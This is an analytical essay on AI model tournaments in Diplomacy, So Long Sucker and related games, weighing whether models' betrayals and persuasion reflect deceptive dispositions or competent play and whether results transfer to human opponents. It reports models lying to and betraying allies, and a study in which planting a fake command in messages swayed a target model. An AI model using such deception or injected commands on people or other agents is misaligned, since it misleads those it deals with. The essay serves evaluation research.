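### Treachery or good play

If a model regularly betrays its allies, under several prompts and when playing as several countries, it may have a disposition to deceive, which would be worrying outside the game as well. Or it may simply be playing well in a game that permits lying and rewards whoever ends up with the most centres, in which case its betrayals need not reflect a general tendency to deceive.

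Some games can't separate these explanations. *So Long Sucker*, a post from early 2026, describes 162 games of So Long Sucker between four models. John Nash and three other game theorists designed the game in 1950 so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. A model that betrays an ally may only be doing what the rules require to win. Success also depended on the length of the game. In short games of about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 9 per cent, but the post reports a "complexity reversal" in games of about 54 turns. A model that seems to be a natural schemer in short games may therefore scheme poorly in long ones.

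Diplomacy is more useful here because betrayal is optional and often unwise. Say that France can take two centres from Italy by breaking a pact, but would lose four if Italy retaliated. The attack gains centres on average only if the chance of retaliation is below one half. A player that is trying to win should pay attention to that chance, while a player with a taste for betrayal should care much less. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the organisers change the game:

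| Change | If the model is disposed to betray | If the model is playing to win |
|---|---|---|
| The ally becomes able to retaliate | Betrays about as often | Betrays less |
| The organisers deduct points for broken promises | Betrays about as often | Betrays less |
| The betrayal gains nothing | Still betrays sometimes | Keeps the agreement |
| The prompt requires honest play | Keeps lying, perhaps less openly | Stops lying |

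Replaying a single phase, as Duffy and colleagues did, would be a good way to test the first of these changes. A researcher could save a position in which France has a pact with Italy, then replay it 120 times with Italian armies close to France's centres and 120 times with them far away. A difference of about 13 percentage points in how often France attacks would exceed the margin of error. The researcher could then repeat the test with a dozen other positions, since one would not be enough for a general conclusion.

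Payne's nuclear games offer some evidence of competent play. Claude wrote that its rival probably expected restraint and that its own escalation "exploits that miscalculation". GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour when there was a deadline, as one would expect from a player that sees less future value in a good reputation. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the same incentive by changing the chance that each round would be the last. With a 10 per cent chance, players can expect nine more rounds on average, but with a 75 per cent chance they can expect only a third of a round, so they have little reason to build trust. The models differed in how they reacted, so they may not all be equally strategic.

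A model that lies in Diplomacy whenever lying helps it could do the same in a negotiation outside the game if its instructions there also stressed winning, so competent play isn't necessarily reassuring. Rules and penalties should restrain such a model because it responds to incentives, whereas one that deceives regardless of incentives would need different training.

A peaceful model raises the same problem in reverse. Claude Opus 4 may have had scruples about betrayal, or it may have been bad at spotting when betrayal would pay. To test this, researchers could show it a position from another player's point of view and ask for that player's most profitable betrayal. If it found the right move but didn't make that move when it held the same position in a game, restraint would be the better explanation.

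### How the 2025 and 2026 results can both be true

The simplest explanation is that the models are different. Every's claim is about Claude Opus 4 and its contemporaries, and the chart appeared more than a year later. If the chart covers newer Claude models, they may betray allies that Claude Opus 4 would not have betrayed. The prompts, opponents and definitions may also have changed, and any of these changes could alter a model's record.

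Claude could even have behaved the same way in both years. "Betrayed the most" is a rank, so it depends on the other models in the comparison. These invented figures, for the share of agreements each model broke, show how that could happen:

| | Claude | Strongest OpenAI model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 45% | 30% |
| 2026 | 10% | 4% | 7% |

Claude can go from the most loyal model to the least loyal without changing its behavior if its rivals start breaking fewer agreements. A reader of the chart needs the rate at which each model breaks agreements to tell whether this happened.

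The two results also seem to conflict on whether deception helps a player win. According to the subtitle of Every's launch article, the models that did best "learned to lie, deceive, and betray". In the 2026 summary, the strongest model wins without needing to deceive. Both could be true of their own games. A player only slightly better than its rivals may need to catch an ally off guard to reach 18 centres, while one that plans much better may win by making sound moves and keeping its allies. Duffy and colleagues, whose paper has the same lead author as the launch article, concluded from their four models that no strategy was more fruitful than the others.

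A chart of this kind could show that GPT-6 Astra won often and lied little, but it couldn't support the claim that the model didn't need to lie. To find out whether lying would have helped, one would have to compare its results with those of the same model playing more deceptively. Low rates of lying also wouldn't mean that GPT-6 Astra can't or won't deceive. In the Blood on the Clocktower games that Patel ran, where the evil team has to bluff to survive, the same model came first and deceived the good team skilfully. If the chart is accurate, GPT-6 Astra lies when a game requires it and mostly doesn't when it can win without lying, which would be a sign of competent play rather than a fixed character.

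To find out whether Claude has changed, somebody could run Claude Opus 4, if it is still available, and a current Claude model in the same harness. Both would need the same prompts, countries, opponents and definition of betrayal. A few dozen games with each model would be enough to detect a large change and far more informative than comparing a launch post with a chart.

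## What persuading another model shows

When Every called o3 a master manipulator, it implied that o3's messages worked on the other players and that some were deceptive. Persuasion here means getting another player to give an order it wouldn't have given without the messages. Duffy and colleagues instead measured how each player labels the others, from enemy to ally, which is easier to record.

Labels and orders can change independently. Suppose Turkey has an army in Bulgaria, and Austria, which labels Turkey an enemy, is about to attack it from Serbia. If Turkey apologises for an old quarrel, Austria may change its label from "Enemy" to "Unfriendly" but attack anyway, so Turkey gains nothing. If Turkey instead warns that Russia is about to enter Budapest, Austria may still label Turkey an enemy but pull its army back to defend the city, which saves Bulgaria.

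Labels may still affect a model's orders, because the harness includes them in the text the model sees when it writes those orders. A friendlier label could lead to friendlier orders, but this claim needs evidence.

### Replaying one phase many times

Critical State Analysis, the replay method that Duffy and colleagues also used to study failed orders, can show what a player would have done without a message, which a full game can't. If only the instruction to one player changes between replays, a difference too large for chance must come from that instruction. But the result applies to one position and one phase, so a lie that wins over a neighbour this turn would count as a success even if it ruins the liar's reputation two turns later.

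### Turkey and its six enemies

For their persuasion study, Duffy and colleagues built a position in spring 1920 in which all six other powers consider Turkey an enemy. Turkey still has four supply centres and four units. Its instructions are to get the others to improve their "relationship status" towards it, and they include a warning that the others will expect manipulation. (The preprint's appendix calls the persuading power France, apparently by mistake.)

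In each trial, which lasted one negotiation phase, the researchers gave Turkey one of six methods to use. Five are ordinary: reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy and an appeal to fairness. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-4.1-mini each played Turkey 20 times with each method, for a total of 360 trials, and Mistral-Small played every target. The researchers counted any move away from "Enemy" as a success, even a single step to "Unfriendly".

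Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Reason, empathy and fairness succeeded so rarely that they might have had no effect. The sixth method, planting a fake command in the messages, succeeded 31 per cent of the time, about as often as the best of the other five. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were the most successful persuaders, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved no significant change by ordinary means.

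Duffy and colleagues give no figure for apologies in the text, but they report that apologies and lies both worked markedly better than the other three ordinary methods. If the best ordinary method did come close to 31 per cent, it must have been apologising, which would have worked nearly three times as often as lying. The study would then be as much about how easily the target is swayed by apologies as about how easily it is deceived.

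The method names also describe what Turkey was told to do, and the paper doesn't report whether Turkey's messages followed those instructions. A model told to apologise might lie by promising a peace it didn't intend to keep. A model told to lie might not fully comply, and its low score would then reflect unwillingness to lie more than a lack of skill.

The poor result for reason may have more to do with the position than with Mistral-Small. Six powers allied against a neighbour with four centres may be right to finish it off, and an honest case for sparing it may be weak. The samples are also small. If each game counts once, a method that failed in all 20 of a model's trials could still have a true success rate of up to 16 per cent, which is higher than the overall rate for lies.

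None of the six conditions has Turkey staying silent, so the study doesn't directly measure how often labels improve without its messages. The near-zero results for three of the methods suggest that this was rare. A bigger gap is that the researchers recorded the labels but not the orders that followed. With little extra work, they could let each replay continue into the order phase and count the attacks on Turkey with and without its messages.

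The paper's conclusion is narrower in the published version than in the preprint. In the preprint, Duffy and colleagues wrote that the results show "how vulnerable to manipulation models are". In the published version, they wrote about the vulnerability of "Mistral-Small, and possibly other models". The narrower wording fits the evidence better because, as they acknowledge in both versions, the study had only one target model.

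### How warmly other players rate a model

Duffy and colleagues also used the labels to compare the tested models in their main benchmark. They turned each label into a number, from 2 for an ally to −2 for an enemy. Players usually get lower ratings as they grow, so a simple average would penalise successful models. The researchers therefore compared each model with the others at the same military size and averaged the differences over all sizes.

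Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other powers rate model A at 0.1 when it has five units, while the average for all tested models with five units is −0.2. With 12 units, A gets −0.5 and the average is −1.0. A is 0.3 points above average with five units and 0.5 above with 12, so its overall figure is their average, 0.4. The other powers rate A higher than the average model with the same number of units, although their ratings of A fall as it gains units.

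In this comparison, which Duffy and colleagues describe as a measure of diplomatic skill, other powers rated o3 more warmly than Kimi-K2. But copies of Devstral-Small gave all the ratings, which might instead reflect how agreeable that model is.

Agreeableness alone can't explain o3's advantage. Every tested model faced the same six raters, so if Devstral-Small were simply generous with its labels, Kimi-K2 would have benefited as well. Something about o3's games must have been different. It could have been o3's messages, but there are at least three other possibilities:

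- o3 may have attacked fewer of its neighbours, or attacked them later. Its orders would then have earned the ratings.
- o3 may have grown faster. Labels start out mostly neutral and become more extreme as the game goes on, so a model that reaches ten units early may get milder ratings than one that reaches ten units late.
- o3 may have eliminated the powers it attacked. An eliminated power presumably gives no more ratings, which would leave only the players that o3 had treated well.

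How agreeable the raters are matters more when asking whether o3 would be as popular elsewhere, because models use the labels differently. In the preprint, Duffy and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in more than 40 per cent of its relationships, while Llama-4-Maverick gave a higher one about 40 per cent of the time. Behaviour that earns a high rating from Devstral-Small might therefore earn a lower one from GPT-4o.

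To test o3's skill at persuasion more directly, researchers could save one position, have o3 and Kimi-K2 each write the messages for the same power, and compare the orders that the other six players give.

### Persuasion measured on people

Experiments on people usually have the control group that the Turkey study lacks. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

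The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.76 points on average. One month after the first of the three experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers also varied the method, as Duffy and colleagues did. Models told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in moral terms, did worse than that instruction.

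Evidence was therefore the best method with people, whereas reason had almost no effect on Mistral-Small. The tasks are so different that these results don't contradict each other. Someone who changes their mind about a policy in a survey loses nothing, while a power that trusts Turkey may lose a supply centre. But the results are good grounds for not generalising from Mistral-Small to people. More persuasive methods also made the models' claims less accurate, so a preference for evidence doesn't protect people from being misled.

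The numbers aren't comparable either. The 11 per cent in Diplomacy is the share of attempts that moved a label at all. The 10.60 points in the survey is an average shift, which could come from everyone shifting by about ten points or from one person in five shifting by about 50.

Even among people, the effect of persuasion depends heavily on the setting. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Another used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it was relevant to the conversation. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

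The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, those effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the gap is that the subject never came up for 40 per cent of the people who had the quietly persuasive chatbot. Diplomacy is closer to the open conversation, because every player has to negotiate and knows that the others want something.

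Both experiments measured opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also measured actions, including commitments of money, among 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. A count of o3's deceptive messages would therefore be weak evidence that they worked.

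### Does success on an artificial target carry over?

No published study seems to have tested whether a model that persuades other models in Diplomacy also persuades people. The closest experiment, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), uses a different game. In it, o3 and human persuaders tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition and had to find out in the other.

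The persuaders had three kinds of target: a programmed bot that always chose the proposal that best fitted its fixed values, people playing a role with assigned values, and people following their own values. The table shows how often the persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, had to find out | People, had to find out | o3, could see | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
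| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the persuaders had to find out what the target wanted, o3 did 23 points worse than people against the bot but 17 points better against role-players. The 17-point lead could be chance, since each side played fewer than 50 games. But the 40-point swing is much larger than its margin of error, about 22 points if the games are independent. Anyone who had judged o3 only by its games against the bot would have badly underestimated it.

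The researchers also calculated that, given o3's conversations with the role-players in this condition, the bot would have accepted o3's proposal 2 per cent of the time, whereas the people accepted it 51 per cent of the time. People often volunteered what they wanted and could favour the persuader when they lost nothing by it, but the bot did neither. The bot isn't a language model, so the experiment shows only that the choice of target can make a great difference.

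Language models are imperfect substitutes for people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a model judge rated how human the changes of belief looked in the targets, the people or models being persuaded, over a conversation. Real people scored 80 out of 100 and an ordinary language model scored 64.7. The ordinary model also yielded too easily to a naive persuader, and replacing it with another simulated target changed which persuading models ranked highest.

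Models also respond to different arguments than people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 6,032 replies from an online forum where people state whether a reply changed their view. Half the replies had done so. The models matched the human verdict on 54 to 59 per cent of the replies, when guessing would give 50, and they agreed with each other considerably more than with people. Purely emotional appeals persuaded people 42 per cent of the time and the models 24 per cent, although there were only about 60 such replies. Turkey's appeals to empathy might therefore have done better with human players than with Mistral-Small.

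Counting any change as a success is also risky when the target is a model. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people who read the same comments. The models changed their positions more often than the people did, but usually by less. If one step from "Enemy" to "Unfriendly" counts as a success, such a model would look easier to persuade than a person who changes position less often but by more.

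Automated tests of persuasion produce conflicting rankings. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine tests on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and among the five most capable models it was zero. Part of the reason is that some models refuse manipulative tasks, so a low score can reflect refusal rather than lack of skill. The researchers left out tournaments because a model's result depends on which other models are playing.

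### The claim that survives

The Turkey study supports the claim that one target, Mistral-Small, in one position, was more likely to report a less hostile label after messages from a model told to apologise or lie than after those from a model told to reason. The ratings support the claim that copies of Devstral-Small labelled o3 more favourably than they labelled Kimi-K2 at the same military size. Neither result shows that the messages changed anyone's orders.

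These claims are useful even without human players. If a company lets Mistral-Small negotiate with other companies' models, its susceptibility to apologies is a practical problem, whether or not people share it. The company would still need to test what the model agrees to, as well as how it labels the other side.

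## What happens when people join the game

Only games with people can show whether results from games among models transfer to human opponents. For Diplomacy, the best evidence comes from Cicero, a program that Meta entered in a human league in 2022. Cicero is old, and Meta built it specifically for Diplomacy, whereas the tournaments use general-purpose models. Unmodified language models have since played bargaining and hidden-role games with people, with mixed results, but apparently not Diplomacy.

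### Cicero in a human league

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports 40 full-press games that Cicero played in a league on the website webDiplomacy between August and October 2022. The league allowed five minutes for each negotiation, and games ended after the game year 1908 if nobody had won. Cicero played against 82 people and sent about 132 messages per game.

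Cicero combined a small language model with a separate planner. It worked roughly like this:

1. The planner predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses orders for Cicero, along with orders that the other player might plausibly agree to and that would help Cicero.
3. The language model, which had trained on messages from 40,408 human games, writes a message that fits those orders.
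4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.

The planner assumes that people look for good moves but also follow human habits. In simplified form, it gives each possible set of orders a probability proportional to

h × e^(Q/λ)

Here h is how often people would choose those orders in that position, Q is how much the orders are worth, and a higher λ keeps the prediction closer to h. Suppose 90 per cent of people would hold and 10 per cent would attack, and attacking is worth one point more. The planner's predicted chance of an attack is 23 per cent when λ is 1 and 86 per cent when λ is 0.25.

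Meta used the same kind of penalty to keep Cicero close to human play while it practised against itself. A general-purpose model in a tournament harness has none of this machinery, which also improved Cicero's messages. Experts rated 37 per cent of them as high quality, compared with 21 per cent when the language model was given neither the plan nor the board.

The league divided 100 points per game in proportion to the square of each player's supply-centre count. If the final counts are 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the leader gets 42 points and the player with five centres gets 10.5. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3. Cicero averaged 25.8, or 1.8 times an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues prefer to say that it more than doubled its opponents' average of 12.4, but that average follows from Cicero's own score, since the other six players split the remaining 74.2 points.

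Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. These results are calibrated because people held the other six seats and the league scored Cicero like everyone else. But they apply to fast games. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped hide Cicero's occasional mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder.

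The other players also didn't know they were facing an AI. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and expected people to treat a known AI differently. In an earlier no-press experiment, several players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Cicero's success is therefore evidence of how well an AI can play when people think it is human.

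Cicero showed in 2022 that a program could negotiate and compete with people at a high level. This result does not show that success among machines carries over to people, because Cicero's designers avoided relying on that assumption by using human play at nearly every stage.

### How much Cicero's messages mattered

Wongkamjan and colleagues organised 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew in advance that a machine was taking part. Cicero won 20 games, but it also held 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games, and the chance of it winning 20 or more would have been about 1 in 100.

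Comparing results by country also favours Cicero. With each country weighted equally, Cicero finished with an average of 6.0 centres and people with 3.3. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and very small for Italy (4.1 to 3.9).

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their intended orders before each negotiation and logged Cicero's own plans. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient gave the suggested order and had not already planned to.

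| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero were about equally persuasive when the recipient was Cicero, and the small difference could be chance, but people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero when the recipient was a person. A test with only machine recipients would have missed most of that gap.

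The figures are approximate. About 8 per cent of messages contained a suggestion, which implies only about 180 attempts by people to persuade each other. Roughly one in five of the successes the software flagged was an error. Players may also have ignored good proposals because they suspected a machine had written them.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won through strategy more than communication. Its low success rate in persuading people supports this, but some of their other evidence comes from games without people. In 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of the copies could send messages. The best kind of message was worth about 0.2 centres more than random messages copied from old games, whereas playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. This shows that messages made little difference between copies of Cicero. They may have helped Cicero more against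 people, since it was never tested without them in those games.

The players were also suspicious of Cicero. They marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as likely lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people, although the automatic count found that Cicero broke fewer commitments. They also lied in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2 per cent of those to each other. Keeping commitments may earn a model less trust from people who know it is a model than from other models.

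### Practising only against oneself

Success among machines does not always carry over to games with people, even when nobody lies and the players don't know each other's identities. The clearest example is DORA, the no-press program that learned without human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* reports how one copy of each program did against six copies of another, using the same scoring as Cicero's league, in which an equal share is 14.3 per cent.

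| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| A program that began with human games and then practised against itself | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA scored no more than an equal share when it played alone among six SearchBots, and SearchBot did not do well alone among six DORAs, so neither was simply stronger than the other. Even the two versions of DORA, which learned by the same method from different random starting points, each did badly when surrounded by copies of the other.

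*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* attributes this to mismatched conventions. If France and Germany both want to take Belgium from England, one has to attack and the other has to support exactly that attack. If both have learned that the stronger neighbour attacks, they will cooperate. If France has learned this convention but Germany has learned that the western neighbour attacks, both may order supports and nobody will move. Each program would do well among players that share its convention.

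A two-player version of the game, with only France and Austria, has no allies to coordinate with. A DORA agent trained for that version beat some of the best human players, averaging 78 per cent over 26 games after an adjustment for luck. Training without human examples was enough to beat people there, so the trouble in the full game probably comes from the need to cooperate.

Three of DORA's opponents in the seven-player tests had learned from human games, which makes them reasonable but imperfect substitutes for people. The follow-up study *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA as playing poorly "with agents other than itself" and addresses this by tying training to human play.

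The argument applies only partly to today's model-only tournaments. A general-purpose model learned its language, and whatever it knows about Diplomacy, largely from human writing. It hasn't spent millions of turns developing private conventions with copies of itself, so its play is unlikely to be as foreign to human players as DORA's.

Language models' play could still drift toward habits that would puzzle people. Training a model on games against other models, as in the follow-up project with Qwen3, rewards whatever works in those games, including such habits. Rewriting prompts until a model wins more often, as in the experiment with Devstral-Small, has a similar but weaker effect. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark also puts one model against six copies of another, as the DORA tests do, so the six copies of Devstral-Small may understand each other better than they understand the tested model.

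### Unmodified models in other games with people

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had an unmodified language model play Diplomacy with people. In Softmax's current league, for instance, people only write the prompts. Studies of similar games often leave people out too. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) gives time and cost as the reasons.

The strongest result for an unmodified model comes from bargaining. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiate with business students at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, the student sold a property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. If the seller would accept $400,000 and the buyer would pay up to $500,000, there is $100,000 to divide, and a price of $440,000 gives the buyer 60 per cent of it. GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent on average. It also did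 significantly better than the students when the researchers removed the extra prompts that helped it track the negotiation and plan.

But GPT-5 was always the buyer. If buying is easier than selling in this exercise, some of GPT-5's advantage came from its role. The researchers could check this by having students negotiate the same sale with each other.

A second exercise was a job negotiation with several terms. GPT-5 had the planning prompts, and the researchers assigned the roles at random. The students, who had just been coached for this kind of problem, took 53.8 per cent of the gains. The main analysis included only 40 sessions, so that lead could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but the sample is also too small to show that the two sides were equally good.

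Zhu and colleagues also ranked 13 models in negotiations with one another. GPT-5 ranked first in haggling over a price without the planning prompts, and it then did well with people in a similar task. The two results agree, but GPT-5 was the only model tested with people. Learning whether the ranking transfers would require testing the lower-ranked models with the same students.

A study of Avalon comes closer, because it tested two AI players both ways. In this game, four good players try to complete quests while two evil players, whose identities the others don't know, try to sabotage the quests. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, put two people on the evil team and one person on the good team with three copies of an AI player. The participants didn't know that any AI was involved.

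One AI player was OpenAI's o4-mini. The other, GRAIL, adds a statistical model that calculates who is likely to be evil. The table compares how often their good teams won against people and against three kinds of AI evil team.

| Good team | Against o4-mini | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against ReCon | Average against AI | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50% | 25% | 5% | 27% | 27% |
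| GRAIL | 90% | 70% | 45% | 68% | 67% |

The last two columns match strikingly well, but partly by luck. Each figure in the last column comes from only 15 games, and o4-mini's four wins are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 8 to 55 per cent. The good teams also included a person in the games against people but not in the other games. Different AI opponents would have changed the average as well, since o4-mini won ten times as often against copies of itself as against ReCon, an earlier AI player that reasons through a fixed series of prompts.

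The ranking of the two players did carry over, although even that gap narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). This is fairly encouraging for transfer, but GRAIL, like Cicero, had already learned from human play, since its statistical part was trained on more than 100,000 human games. Rahimirad and colleagues also found that GRAIL remained less certain about who was evil when it faced people, which they take as a sign that people deceive better than the models do.

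*MultiMind* (2025), a smaller study of a short version of Werewolf, found that its own AI player's lead shrank when people joined. Eight volunteers each played ten games with four AI players. The study's AI player still had the highest win rate and drew the fewest votes from people. Since four of the five players in each game were AIs, the games were still mostly contests among AI players.

### From 70 per cent to 3.7 per cent in So Long Sucker

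The largest failure of transfer was in So Long Sucker, the four-player betrayal game. After running games among models, the project opened its website to the public in January 2026, and each visitor played against three models. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports that people won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had won 70 per cent of long games among models but won 3.7 per cent of its games with people.

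In the games among models, Gemini had offered to keep other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promised to return them and then declared the bank closed. The project concludes that "AI deception works on AI, not on humans (yet)". The two percentages alone are not enough to support that conclusion.

The 70 per cent is seven wins in ten games, so Gemini's long-run rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The result also depends on game length. *SLS-Bench v1*, the project's ranking, shows that Gemini won only 9.3 per cent of the short games among models. The project doesn't report whether its visitors played short or long games. If they mostly played short ones, the fair comparison would be between 9.3 and 3.7 per cent, a much smaller drop.

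A strong player also leaves fewer wins for everyone else. People won 88.4 per cent of the games, so the three models shared the remaining 11.6 per cent, an average of 3.9 per cent each. Gemini won 3.7 per cent, which is close to that average. It no longer led the other models, but its win rate was almost certain to fall below 10 per cent once a player who wins nearly nine games in ten joined.

Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, by contrast, won none of the long games among models but 9.4 per cent of its games with people, more than twice Gemini's share. A quiet style may work well against people, who seldom targeted Qwen3. But 9.4 per cent is only about 11 wins, and Qwen3 mostly played alongside Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3, while Gemini usually played alongside Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS. *SLS-Bench v1* calls itself exploratory for this reason, and only three models have enough games for an overall score.

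The visitors chose to play, and most didn't finish. About 5,700 sessions led to 605 completed games. The project argues that people weren't quitting because they were losing, since they had been knocked out in only 20 of the 2,900 games they abandoned after at least one turn. That rules out bias from people quitting after they are eliminated, but not the more likely bias from people quitting when they fall behind, because a player can be losing long before being eliminated. In 98 per cent of the abandoned games, nobody had been eliminated yet.

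Another explanation is that the models fought each other. When a model captured a pile and chose whose chip to remove, it chose another model's chip 86 per cent of the time. Random choices would have produced 67 per cent, because two of its three opponents were models. The models therefore did favour the human player, but by less than the 86 per cent figure suggests. A player whose three opponents are fighting each other has a good chance of winning without detecting any of their lies.

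The project is good evidence that people who finished these games usually beat these models. It is also a reason not to assume that the best player among models will dominate people. It is unclear how much of the change came from failed deception, because a lie that nobody believed and a bad move can both lower a win rate.

### Why results might transfer, and why they might not

Tactical skill is what's most likely to carry over from model-only Diplomacy to games with people. A supported attack dislodges an unsupported army no matter who commands it, and a model that writes valid orders and keeps track of the board has an advantage against any opponent. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 in no-press games is therefore more likely to carry over than the friendly ratings o3 received from Devstral-Small. But a tactical lead could shrink against people who punish mistakes that Devstral-Small overlooks.

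Training on human text is another reason for optimism. A language model can propose an alliance in words that a person understands, and it has probably read advice that human players follow. DORA had neither advantage. But a model that knows how people talk may still not respond as they do. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness. Total gains could be similar even when behaviour differed. A model that has learned to demand a lot from agreeable opponents may have less success with people who care whether a deal is fair.

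People may also recognise a model by its phrasing. Rahimirad and colleagues report that their AI teammates were easy for people to detect because they repeated themselves. In So Long Sucker, the models used the phrase "as promised" 1,000 times in 607 games with people, often just before or after breaking a promise. A player who notices such a pattern can treat it as a warning.

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players could reliably identify Cicero, averaging 0.81 out of 1 by the end of a game. The score combines the share of machines a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. But most of the opponents in those games were Cicero, so a player who called everyone a machine would also have scored about 0.8. People who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers, which is more convincing evidence that they had learned to recognise it.

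Recognizing an AI matters because Diplomacy players can choose whom to attack. If six people know the seventh player is an AI, they may agree to eliminate it first, as some players in Meta's earlier experiment had hoped to do. They may also refuse its offers even when a deal would help them. No power has this disadvantage in a model-only tournament.

People who play together regularly also remember betrayals. A betrayal that gains two centres is worthwhile in a single game, but the betrayer ends up behind if neighbours become more cautious and it loses half a centre in each of the next five games as a result. Models in these tournaments normally start every game with no memory of the last, so betraying in one game doesn't hurt them in later ones. Cicero's league hid players' names during games, which largely removed this penalty there too. A model that often betrays its allies and does well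 against other models, or in a few anonymous games with people, could therefore do much worse in a club where everyone knows its record.

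## How to compare models with human play

Testing a model against people is expensive, but cheaper comparisons can provide part of the answer. How much they provide depends on whether a claim is about rank or level of play. A claim about level needs a comparison with a player outside the tournament, such as a novice, a club player or a program with a record against people.

### First place in a weak field

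In McPheeters's StarCraft benchmark of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished well ahead of the other models. That ranking doesn't show how poorly its programs did against the strongest human-written ones, which they beat in only 7 per cent of games, or about 19 out of 270.

The gap is visible because every program plays the same 13 opponents, including ten competitive human-written programs. The previous version of the benchmark used Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, so ratings from games among models can't show whether the whole field is strong or weak.

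The 7 per cent figure comes from comparing programs that a model wrote in one hour with other programs, not with people playing StarCraft.

Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy benchmark also uses a fixed opponent, Devstral-Small. Nobody seems to have tested Devstral-Small against people, so a model that beats it easily could be an expert or just a competent beginner.

### Measures that need no opponent

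The easiest measures to collect come from the game record. The harness already logs invalid orders, and a short program could also count missed captures. Suppose that in autumn 1901 a French army in Burgundy stands next to Belgium, an empty supply centre that no foreign unit can reach. If the army holds, France gives up a centre and the new unit it would bring. A model that often misses such captures is playing like a beginner, whoever its opponents are.

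The count would need some care in full-press games, because France, for example, may leave Belgium alone after promising it to England. Players have less reason to leave a free centre alone in no-press games, where they can't exchange messages.

These measures are better at revealing weakness than strength. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with an experiment in which Llama 3, a small general-purpose model, played no-press games against six copies of DipNet, a program that learned from human games. An equal share of the points is again 14.3 per cent. When Llama 3 chose the orders for all its units at once, it scored 0.2 per cent. When it chose for one unit at a time from a short list, it scored 9.9 per cent, which was much better but still below an equal share. It reached 29.4 per cent only after the researchers had also trained it on the game.

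### Programs that have played people

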